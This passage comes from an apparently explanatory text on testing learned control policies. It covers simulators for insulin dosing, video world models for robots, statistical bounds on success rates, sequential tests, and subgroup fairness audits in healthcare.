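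The policy may also have scored highly partly because it learned the simulator's meal times. Each meal began within 30 minutes of a fixed time. In the one-day record that Zhao and colleagues examined, insulin peaked about half an hour before breakfast and the morning snack, and they suggest that the policy had learned to anticipate them. If a real patient slept late, the same policy could deliver insulin for a meal the patient had not yet eaten.

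The FDA accepted the simulator as a replacement for animal tests, and accepted its first two versions only for a single meal, so the acceptance does not settle these doubts. Zhao and colleagues' virtual patients ate four to six times a day. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, which tests another reinforcement learning controller on 20 virtual patients, nevertheless cites the acceptance and credits the simulator with "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability".

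Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that handle meals without users reporting them. Of these, 38 used only simulated data, 24 used data from patients and seven used both. Two of the algorithms were reinforcement learning controllers, which their developers had tested only on virtual patients. One kept glucose in range 89.6% of the time. The other kept it in range 71.2% of the time, compared with 76.2% for a system in which users reported meals, and its virtual patients spent more time with low glucose (0.9% compared with 0.1%). The review's search ended in August 2025 and its criteria excluded some clinical trials, so it does not cover every controller that has been tested on people. Among the algorithms it did cover, reinforcement learning controllers were less far along in testing than older methods,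 several of which had already gone through small trials with patients.

One result in the review suggests how much the choice of simulator can matter. The same meal-detection method was tested on virtual patients from two widely used simulators, UVA/Padova and the Hovorka model. Compared with treatment without automatic control, it increased the time in range by 10.5 percentage points on UVA/Padova and 16.0 on the Hovorka model. It also increased the time with low glucose by 0.4 points on UVA/Padova and 2.7 on the Hovorka model, almost seven times as much. A tester would need data from patients to tell which estimate of this added risk is closer to the truth.

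### Testing a robot inside generated video

A conventional robot simulator calculates movement from the laws of physics, and someone has to build a digital model of every object in the scene. A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts what will be observed after each action. For a robot that relies on cameras, it generates video. The policy chooses an action based on the generated images, the world model generates the next images, and the process repeats.

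*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest such comparison described here that used a real robot. The researchers adapted the company's Veo video generator to predict the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras. They then ran eight versions of a vision-language-action model in this simulator on five tasks, such as putting grapes in a particular compartment of a box. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some instructions with spelling mistakes or in another language. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. Across all their experiments, the researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

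The world model's predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones, and it ranked the policies accurately. But it underestimated the real robot's success rates, much like the simulator in the invented example at the start of this section. Its known faults include objects appearing from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else.

The researchers also measured *mean maximum rank violation*. They compared each policy with the policies that the simulator misranked relative to it, found the largest difference in real success rate, and averaged these differences across all policies. The result is zero if the simulator orders every pair correctly. If two policies with real success rates of 90% and 80% swap places and a third is ranked correctly, the result is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07.

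In another experiment, researchers used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to move, and built matching real scenes. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation with real success was 0.86, though a correlation across so few conditions is imprecise. The videos also revealed one cause of failure, as the robot often went for a familiar object, such as a banana, when told to move an unfamiliar brush.

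The safety tests are directly relevant to a robot arm that shares a bench with a person. The researchers used a language model to help generate scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, so that only running the policy would show whether it acted safely. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was near the block. The simulated gripper touched the hand as it reached. In another, the simulated robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way.

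Generated video can therefore expose a real hazard before anyone puts a hand in front of the robot. But the study gives only examples and does not report how many predicted hazards failed to appear on the real robot, or how many real hazards the world model missed. Testers can use such a model to find dangerous scenes worth checking, but the results do not support using it to declare a scene safe.

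### Getting the score right and the failure wrong

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether world models reproduce the way policies fail. Its main results compare seven world models with RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, on 20 tasks for two-armed robots. Five policies attempted each task 50 times. Because the reference is a simulator, the researchers could repeat its runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

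| Measure | RoboTwin repeated | Best world model | Range across all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of policies' success rates | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.31 to 0.60 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6 points | 16 points | 16 to 34 points |
| Correlation of how often policies fail at each stage | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

Failures were either planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, or execution errors, such as dropping the right one. DW05, the world model with the best correlation for success rates, had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stage at which policies failed. In RoboTwin, a policy arranging blocks by size failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer relying on DreamDojo would therefore have worked on placement instead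 of grasping, the policy's actual weakness.

The benchmark also included 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut success from 100% to zero. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across all pairs and models, 95% of predictions understated the size of the change. This is partly because the researchers chose pairs with large changes, and no model can overstate a fall from 100% to zero. The models also often got the direction wrong. Even the best model for each kind of change got the direction right in only 59% to 76% of pairs.

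These results do not contradict the Veo study, which used a different world model adapted to one robot and did not measure the stage of failure. They give only limited support to the claim that a simulator can match success rates and still misrepresent failures, because only one of the seven models, DW05, really tests it. DW05 supports the claim, but the other six models had success-rate correlations of 0.26 or less, so they did not match success rates. For a safety test, the missed boundaries are probably the most serious problem, because if a policy looks reliable in both positions of the bottle, testers have no reason to test the second one.

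Testers can look for these weak spots by running a falsification search on the simulator. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) search for ordinary starting positions and actions for which a world model's prediction is badly wrong. In one experiment, on pushing a T-shaped block, the search could try 64 of 12,016 valid set-ups. It found an error above a set threshold in 54.7% of attempts, compared with 40.6% for standard Bayesian optimisation and 10.9% for random search. The difference between the new method and Bayesian optimisation could be due to chance.

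A search for the largest errors will find some that are large partly by chance, so Shi and colleagues retested the set-ups they found with new random seeds, and the errors recurred. Set-ups close to the worst ones also had large errors, averaging 1.25 on the study's scale, compared with at most 0.61 around other set-ups. The world model was therefore unreliable across whole regions of set-ups, and testers should use real trials there instead.

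### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A tester who knows that a simulator is biased can measure the bias and subtract it. The method requires some *paired* trials, in which the same policy attempts the same scene once in the simulator and once for real. The corrected estimate is

average result in many simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 66% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The tester draws another 20 scenes at random from the same mix and runs each one both in simulation and on the real arm. The arm succeeds in 16 of the real trials (80%) and 14 of the simulated ones (70%), so the tester adds the 10-point difference to 66% and gets a corrected estimate of 76%. This estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is badly biased, because the paired trials measure the simulator's bias and the correction removes it. Machine-learning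 researchers call this approach *prediction-powered inference*.

Whether it beats using the 20 real trials alone depends on how often the two results agree scene by scene. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(σ_d²/n + σ_s²/N)

where σ_d² is the variance of the paired differences, σ_s² is the variance of the simulated results, n is the number of pairs and N is the number of other simulated runs. Two simulators can have the same success rates and very different values of σ_d²:

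| Result in the 20 paired scenes | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 14 | 12 |
| Only the real arm succeeds | 2 | 4 |
| Only the simulated arm succeeds | 0 | 2 |
| Both fail | 4 | 2 |
| Corrected estimate | 76% | 76% |
| Standard error | 6.9 points | 12.1 points |

The 20 real trials alone give an estimate of 80% with a standard error of 8.9 points. Adding simulator A makes the estimate as precise as one from about 34 real trials. Adding simulator B makes it less precise, because simulator B fails in different scenes from the real arm. In this example, the correction helps only if the simulated and real results disagree in fewer than about one scene in six. Multiplying the simulated results by a factor β, as Parashar and colleagues do when they search for failures, limits the loss of precision. For simulator B, the best β is about 0.2, which lowers the standard error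 to about 8.7 points, only slightly better than the real trials alone.

The paired scenes must also represent real use, including scenes with a person at the bench. In medicine, pairing requires a virtual copy of each patient. A test of the exercise simulator compared the time that each of 20 patients spent in the target range with the time that the patient's virtual copy spent there. A hospital could average such differences to correct the results of a simulated trial, but only after real patients had used the new controller.

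Rare failures are the hardest case. Suppose an arm hits a person's hand in 3 of 10,000 simulated runs, and 300 paired trials with a dummy hand produce no contact in either the simulator or reality. Every paired difference is zero, so the correction and its calculated standard error are both zero. The estimate stays at 3 in 10,000 and looks precise, but by the rule of three, the real arm could still hit the hand in up to 1% of scenes where the simulated arm misses it, more than 30 times the simulated rate.

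## Controlled trials on physical robots

Testers judge a simulator against trials on the real robot, but careless trials can also give misleading results. Suppose an engineer tests two policies for the arm that picks up parts, running the old one in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, and the new one succeeds more often. The afternoon light may have suited the cameras better. Because she hopes the new policy is an improvement, she may also have put the parts in slightly easier places for it, or scored it more generously when a part landed on the rim of the basket.

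### Setting up a fair comparison

The Toyota Research Institute designed a set of trials to prevent these errors. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by the institute's LBM team, compares policies trained on a single task with *large behaviour models*, which are policies trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The team grouped its runs on real robots into bundles. In each bundle, every policy made one attempt from the same starting arrangement of objects. The policies ran in random order so that changes in the light during the day would not favour any of them. Before each run, the operator, who did not know which policy was next, moved the objects until the live camera image matched an overlaid picture of the intended arrangement.

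Operators also answered a written list of yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped or dropped the apple. Other people then checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, some of them from earlier rounds of testing. The discrepancy was 2.3% for overall success and about 6% for the individual questions. Errors of that size matter little when policies succeed about half the time, but they would far outnumber events that happen once in a thousand runs. Testers who want to know how often an arm touches someone should therefore use a force sensor on a dummy hand rather than rely on an observer.

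The success rule also needs a time limit. Toyota's policies succeeded more often at turning a mug the right way up on the real robot than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run at a fixed time, whereas the operator decided when to stop the real runs. When the team cut off the real runs at the simulator's limit, their success rate was about as low as in simulation.

For a safety test, the written rule also has to define harm, which an arm can cause even while it finishes its task. In this invented example, two policies each make 100 runs beside a dummy hand:

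| Result | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no contact | 90 | 93 |
| Success, but the arm touched the hand | 0 | 2 |
| Failure, no contact | 10 | 4 |
| Failure, and the arm touched the hand | 0 | 1 |

Policy B had the higher success rate, with 95 successful runs to policy A's 90, but it touched the hand three times, twice in successful runs. This could be chance, because B would make all three contacts about one time in eight if both policies were equally likely to touch the hand. The engineer should still find out what happened in those three runs before using B, because each shows that contact is possible. She also needs a threshold for how hard a touch must be to count as harmful, which she can take from robot safety standards.

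### What nine successes in ten can show

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate. The lower end of a 95% interval is the true rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 9 successes in 10 runs, the lower end p solves

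10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives 55.5%. The upper end solves 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 99.7%. The policy may fail almost half the time or almost never.

More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. The second and third rows of this table are examples from the chip maker NVIDIA, which warns that most published robot benchmarks use too few runs to tell two policies apart:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
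|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 63 of 70 | 90% | 80.5% to 95.9% |
| 927 of 1,030 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.8% |
| 61 of 100 | 61% | 50.7% to 70.6% |

The last row shows the best score among the language models that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested as controllers for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The test had ten household and industrial tasks, with ten scored episodes of each. The interval in the table wrongly treats these 100 episodes as independent trials of one kind.

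The model would also score 61 if it always succeeded at six of the tasks, always failed at three and succeeded once in ten attempts at the last. Repeating the same ten tasks would then give very nearly 61 again, so an interval of 51% to 71% is too wide for predicting the result of a repeat. It is much too narrow for predicting how the model would do on other household and industrial tasks, because the test sampled only ten tasks. Six successes in ten tasks give an interval of 26% to 88%.

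Real results probably fall between these extremes. If the correlation between episodes of the same task is 0.5, ten episodes count as about 1.8 independent trials (10/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). The whole test is then equivalent to about 18 independent trials, and the interval runs from roughly 36% to 83%. The same problem affects physical trials, such as a hundred picks from one bin on one afternoon.

### Bounding the worst plausible performance

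A developer deciding whether to use a policy needs to know how low its success rate might be. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, show how to get the tightest lower bound on that rate from a small number of runs. With 9 successes in 10, the standard 95% lower bound is 61%. (This is higher than the 55.5% above because all of the permitted 5% error is on one side.) Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the bound, which then falls between 61% and 74%, depending on the number drawn.

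Because successes come in whole numbers, the standard bound is more cautious than its stated 95%. Adding the random number makes the error rate exactly 5%, but it also means that two laboratories with the same nine successes can report different bounds.

The paper also covers continuous scores, such as the arm's closest distance to a dummy hand. It bounds the whole distribution of the score, because a policy with a good average can still do very badly in some runs. The standard version of this bound adds √(ln 20/(2n)) to the observed share of runs below any given distance, where n is the number of runs. For 50 runs, that is 17 percentage points. If the arm came within 10 centimetres of the hand in 2 of 50 runs, or 4%, the true share could be as high as 21%. Vincent and colleagues use a tighter version, but with 50 runs the true share of close passes could still be much higher than the observed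 share.

All of these bounds assume that no run affects another and that conditions stay the same throughout. Vincent and colleagues therefore advise testers to record, before the first run, how many runs they will do and how they will choose the starting conditions. The bound is invalid if a tester keeps going until enough runs have succeeded, or if conditions change between runs, as the light does when testing continues through sunset.

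A bound covers only the conditions sampled, so Vincent and colleagues tested policies directly in unfamiliar surroundings. They argue that people are often bad at guessing which changes will cause problems.

### Toyota's 1,800 real runs

The Toyota team trained its large models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It tested a model before and after *fine-tuning* (further training on the one task being tested). For comparison, it trained other policies from scratch on that task alone. The team ran each policy 50 times on real robots or about 200 times in simulation for each task and condition. The dataset for the later journal version, *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026), covers 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

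The table shows how often the fine-tuned model had a significantly higher success rate than the single-task policy. The changed conditions included different lighting and object positions.

| Tasks | Conditions | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the large model's training | Usual | 2 of 3 | 3 of 16 |
| Included in the large model's training | Changed | 2 of 5 | 10 of 16 |
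| New, with many steps | Usual | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| New, with many steps | Changed | Not tested | 1 of 5 |

When the team pooled the tasks, the fine-tuned model was significantly better in every set of tests. On the tasks from its training, its advantage in simulation grew when conditions changed. But success rates fell on most tasks, so the changes affected the ranking of the policies less than their performance. On the new tasks, success in changed conditions was so rare that only one comparison was significant. The share of steps completed was more informative, and by that measure the fine-tuned model was better on four of the five new tasks.

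The policies may still differ in the comparisons that were not significant. If two policies succeed about half the time, their success rates have to differ by about 20 percentage points for an ordinary significance test to separate them with 50 runs each, or by about 10 points with 200 runs each. This is one reason to be careful about comparing the two columns of the table.

The large model did much worse without fine-tuning. On the real robot in the usual conditions, it performed worse overall than the single-task policies. The team later found an error in how they had scaled the training data, which may have contributed to this result.

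Fine-tuning also had one bad result, on a simulated task of turning a cup upside down. The fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 runs, mainly because the robot never left its starting position in 89 of them. Cowling's arm had often failed in the same way. This did not happen in the harder version of the task, where conditions were changed, so a tester who had tried only that version would have missed the fault.

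The study provides good evidence about which training method works better, but it was not designed to show that any policy is reliable. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of about 50%, because differences are easiest to see at that level. The team notes that it could easily have raised or lowered the rates by changing the range of starting positions. The reported uncertainty also covers only one trained version of each policy, and retraining could produce a better or worse one.

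### Stopping early without raising the error rate

Fifty runs per policy on every task take a lot of robot time, so testers would like to stop as soon as one policy is clearly better. Ordinary statistical tests are unreliable when used this way, because each check is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a real difference. If two policies are equally good, a tester who applies a test at the 5% level once, at the end, has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. Checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance to about 14%, and ten checks raise it to about 19%.

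Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use an *anytime-valid* test, which keeps its error rate however often the tester looks. The test keeps a running total X, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, one with each policy, it updates the total:

new X = old X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

Here r₁ is the new policy's result and r₀ is the old policy's, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much each pair of results counts. If X reaches 20 (1/0.05), the tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better.

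With ξ = 0.5, X grows by half when only the new policy succeeds and halves when only the old one does. If both succeed or both fail, X stays the same. Eight wins in a row for the new policy bring X to 25.6, which is enough. If the old policy wins once, the new one needs ten wins.

When the two policies are equally good, X is like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 and cannot go into debt, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. This result, known as *Ville's inequality*, holds no matter how often the tester checks X. The method also adjusts ξ during the test to reach a decision sooner. It chooses each value using only the results of earlier pairs, so that the game stays fair.

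To see how many runs this would save, Snyder and colleagues replayed Toyota's results for the ten new multi-step tasks, five real and five simulated. They applied their test first to success or failure alone and then to partial credit for the steps completed:

| | Original plan | Success or failure | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on the real robot | 500 | 388 | 286 |
| Runs in simulation | 2,000 | 1,488 | 598 |

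The 70% saving in runs came from simulation with partial-credit scoring. On the real robot, the saving was 43%, and an older anytime-valid method did slightly better, needing 260 runs. Another test, which handles only success-or-failure results, needed 376 real runs. The savings depend on the original plan of 50 runs per policy, which Snyder and colleagues call arbitrary.

Partial credit speeds up the decision partly because it compares how far the policies get through a task, not how often they complete it. On an apple-cutting task, after 29 pairs of runs the test had detected a difference in steps completed, but it found no difference in success rates after all 50. Knowing which policy gets further may help a developer choose a training method, but a customer who needs sliced apples would care more about the success rate.

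Stopping early also leaves less evidence about harm. On the breakfast-table task, the partial-credit test needed only 12 pairs of runs. Even if the new policy had touched nobody in its 12 runs, its contact rate could be as high as 22%, compared with 6% after 50 runs without contact. A tester can stop comparing the policies then, but should keep running the better one to look for dangerous failures.

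### The other 4% at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced as the company's most capable yet. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes a trial on production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by Apptronik, picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers. They succeeded 96% of the time, though the work is still a proof of concept.

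DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. Without the number of trials, readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the success rate. A 96% success rate, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99.9% with 25 trials, 90% to 99% with 100, and 94.6% to 97.1% with 1,000.

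The meaning of the 96% success rate also depends on what counted as one attempt. Suppose each container holds ten brackets, errors are independent, and the robot handles 1,000 brackets a day. If 96% is the rate for single brackets, the robot would make 40 errors a day and fill only 66% of containers without a mistake. If 96% is the rate for whole containers, it would make about four errors a day.

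In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, is reported as saying that a few weeks of additional training markedly improved performance, which fell only slightly when the robot moved from the laboratory to the real production line. The model's success varied widely on other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. A factory that wanted to use the robot for a different job would need to test it on that job.

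The other 4% could include very different failures. The robot might leave a bracket in the bin, which wastes a few seconds, or put one in the wrong slot, which could lead a worker to fit the wrong part. It might also drop one where someone could trip over it, or swing an arm into a person. A useful report would count each type of failure separately. It would also count the times staff or an automatic failure detector stopped the robot, because some of those runs might otherwise have ended in injury.

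Along with those counts, the factory would still need to record who was within the robot's reach. A robot that works behind a fence cannot hit anyone, so 10,000 runs without an injury would be no evidence that it is safe beside a person. To test its safety around people, the factory would have to put something in the robot's way, starting with a dummy, and vary where that obstacle stands and how it moves.

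## Audits of performance across groups of people

A dosing policy can lower deaths overall while raising them among patients with kidney disease, and a robot arm that never touches a standing worker may still hit one who uses a wheelchair. Testers look for such differences with a *subgroup audit*, in which they report results and their uncertainty separately for each group of people. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on designing humanoid robots, calls this breakdown essential where appropriate and lawful.

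For a policy that acts over time, an audit can compare at least four things:

| Comparison | Question for the sepsis dosing policy |
|---|---|
| Actions given the same need | Do equally ill men and women get the same doses? |
| Harm rates | How often does each group receive a dangerous dose? |
| Benefit over usual care | How many more patients in each group survive than under clinicians alone? |
| Error in the inputs | Are the blood pressure and oxygen readings equally accurate in each group? |

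A policy that harms all groups at the same rate can still benefit them unequally. For example, if usual care served one group badly, the policy may bring that group a large benefit and the others none. Robotics has no settled fairness measures of its own, according to *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022), which adapts measures from machine learning.

To compare the actions taken for two people, an auditor must show that they had the same need. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) propose learning a treatment policy from the records of one group of sepsis patients and applying it to another. If a policy that imitates the treatment of men would have given women more vasopressor than they received, doctors may have treated women less intensively than similar men. Differences in severity that the records don't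 capture could also explain the result. An auditor testing a learned policy can instead enter the same patient's data twice, changing only the recorded sex. That test misses any difference that arises through other inputs, such as the type of insurance.

### Equal treatment and equal benefit

Suppose a health programme can make 60 home visits to people at high risk of a hospital admission. Groups A and B have 100 members each, with 40 at high risk in A and 60 in B. A visit prevents an admission for half of the high-risk people in group A but only a quarter of those in group B, perhaps because they live further from a clinic. The programme could share out the visits in several ways:

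| Rule | Visits to A | Visits to B | Admissions prevented in A | Admissions prevented in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the most admissions | 40 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Visit the same share of members | 30 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Visit the same share of those at high risk | 24 | 36 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Prevent the same number of admissions | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If the programme uses all its visits, no split gives the groups both equal treatment rates and equal benefit. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the usual fairness measures for predictors are also incompatible under realistic conditions. They recommend choosing the measure according to the harm each error causes. For a sepsis alarm, they would compare how many cases it misses in each group, because delayed treatment can kill. For a predicted risk of death, they would check that the probabilities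 are accurate in each group, because doctors use them in conversations about whether to continue treatment.

### When past spending stands in for need

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used algorithm for identifying patients who needed extra care gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. The algorithm used health costs as a proxy for health needs. Roy and colleagues, who summarise the study, suggest that Black patients had lower recorded costs because they had used less care in the past. The algorithm's overall performance figures did not reveal the problem.

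A gap like this can sustain itself. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but last year group A received an average of $10,000 of care per person and group B received $8,000. A policy gives $2,000 of extra care to everyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000. If everyone's costs are close to their group's average, next year's records will show about $12,000 per person for group A and $8,000 for group B. A policy retrained on those records would treat group B as even less in need. An audit that only compared predicted with actual costs might find no error in either group.

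The same can happen on the road. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that American studies have found drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians, who wait about 32% longer to cross. Long waits can make people impatient and more likely to take risks. A driving policy that imitated these drivers would also make Black pedestrians wait longer, and *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors* warns that AI systems could encode existing disparities between pedestrians.

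### An oxygen reading that is too high

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually on a finger, that estimates blood oxygen from the light passing through the skin. Darker skin can make it read too high. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests in hospital patients and counted cases of hidden low oxygen, where the oximeter read at least 92% but the true value was below 88%. According to Roy and colleagues, these cases were three times as common in Black patients as in White patients.

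A closed-loop oxygen controller would pass this error on to the patient. Suppose the controller aims for a reading of 94% and one patient's oximeter reads 3 points too high:

1. The patient's true saturation is 94%, but the oximeter reads 97%.
2. The controller responds by reducing the oxygen supply.
3. It stops when the reading reaches 94%, which leaves the true value at 91%.

With an error of 7 points, the patient's true oxygen level would settle at 87%, and the controller would have caused low oxygen that the reading doesn't show. The error is always in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out over time as random errors partly do. The controller receives only the reading, so it can't notice, as a nurse might, that the patient is short of breath.

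The controller's log would show every patient at 94%, so auditors who checked only that log would find no difference between groups. To detect one, they would need blood samples from patients with a range of skin tones. Testing in a simulator would reveal the problem only if the simulator's developers had included a sensor error that depends on skin tone.

Raising everyone's target by 3 points would give extra oxygen to patients whose readings are accurate, and too much oxygen can also do harm. Staff could instead use a blood sample to correct each patient's readings, if the error stays stable. The problem extends beyond oxygen controllers, since the sepsis data Jeong and colleagues use to learn treatment policies also include oximeter readings.

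### Fifty people in a thousand

A group that makes up 5% of 1,000 test cases has 50 members. Even if the policy fails none of them, the 95% upper bound on the group's failure rate is 5.8%. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 members with no failures to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. That would take 60,000 test cases with the same mix of people, so testers usually do better to recruit extra people from small groups.

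Differences between groups are also hard to detect. If the policy fails for 10% of the other 950 people, the failure rate in the group of 50 would have to be about 24% for an ordinary significance test to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

Combining characteristics produces still smaller groups. If ten of the 50 are over 80, a failure rate of 26% is still possible for that group even when the test finds no failures among those ten. Even large datasets can contain few people in such combined groups. Fewer than 20 of the face images described in *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models* (2025) showed an African-American face expressing fear.

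Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the results with the k smallest p-values. But a stricter test misses more real harm. Auditors can limit this loss by choosing a few important comparisons in advance and checking any other large gaps on new data.

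Many records omit the characteristics that an auditor wants to compare. Researchers sometimes infer them, and *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (2025) presents software that does this from faces. Wrong labels tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a policy fails for 10% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size. If a random 20% of the labels in each group are wrong, the audit will show failure rates of about 12% and 18%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

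### Testing the audit itself

Roy and colleagues built disparities into synthetic patient records to see whether an audit could find them. They used risk predictors, not treatment policies, for 16 diseases and compared groups on 15 characteristics. Their main measure was the largest difference between groups in either the share of true cases caught or the share of healthy people wrongly flagged. They also estimated the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect:

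2.8 × √(0.42/n)

where n is the number of true cases in the smallest group. Four of the characteristics show how misleading the size of a gap or its significance can be without n:

| Characteristic | Average gap | True cases in the smallest group | Smallest reliably detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
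| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap for race was larger than the gap for food security but was significant less often, because the smallest racial group had few cases. For age, the audit couldn't determine whether performance was equal or the gap was too small to detect. The formula for the smallest detectable gap is only a rough guide. For disability, it gave a limit of 0.17, but the average gap was 0.10 and the gap was significant in all 16 diseases.

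Another part of the audit was supposed to identify the cause of a performance gap between groups. The researchers ran it 48 times on models that relied on misleading inputs, but set it to examine the wrong inputs. In 36 runs it reported no material disparity, and in the other 12 it attributed the gap to errors in the patients' recorded outcomes. The results gave no sign that the check had failed. Auditors should therefore report which inputs they examined and how small a gap they could have detected.

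### Two policies for Medicaid patients

Two studies from 2025 use records from Waymark, a company that coordinates care for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Both train policies that recommend actions such as a phone call, a home visit or a referral. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy called HACO, which applies one risk threshold to everyone. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presents FG-FARL, which sets a separate threshold for each group.

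In both studies, the reward is negative when an adverse event follows, such as an emergency visit or an unplanned hospital admission. A return closer to zero therefore means fewer recorded events. The brackets in this table give 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Returns in the HACO study | Estimated return under FG-FARL |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.150 (−0.154 to −0.147) | −0.123 (−0.153 to −0.095) |
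| White | −0.177 (−0.179 to −0.174) | −0.127 (−0.151 to −0.107) |
| Asian | −0.199 (−0.206 to −0.192) | −0.156 (−0.224 to −0.103) |
| Hispanic | −0.206 (−0.212 to −0.199) | −0.199 (−0.273 to −0.130) |
| Other | −0.218 (−0.221 to −0.216) | −0.206 (−0.235 to −0.180) |

The HACO figures have narrow intervals, but they appear to be the returns recorded under past care, in which case they don't show how the new policy would affect any group. The age groups total about 266,000 and the sex groups about 168,000, although both should describe the same data. Basu and colleagues counted patients of unknown sex as male, so the reported difference between men and women may partly reflect whose sex was missing from the records.

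The FG-FARL figures are doubly robust estimates of results under the new policy, but they come from only 2,000 episodes. The intervals for Black and White patients don't overlap with the one for "Other", although Basu and colleagues say the estimates overlap across groups. Within each group, their p-values compare FG-FARL with a reweighted imitation of past decisions, so they don't test the differences between groups. The two policies' estimated returns match to three decimal places in every group. The audit therefore provides no evidence that FG-FARL would benefit any group more than imitating past care would.

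One version of FG-FARL was meant to cap the harm rate in each group at about 3.1%. This was the harm rate in situations that a single threshold would class as safe, about 1.1%, plus a tolerance of 2 percentage points. In the HACO study, adverse events followed about 1.8% of all decisions, so the cap would have had little effect. This version classed more than 99% of situations as safe in every racial group.

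The reward may also have the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found. A patient who is seriously ill but can't get to a hospital has no recorded visit, which counts as a good result. Black patients had the best returns in both studies, and the records alone can't show whether they were healthier or had less access to care.

### Adding data can widen a gap

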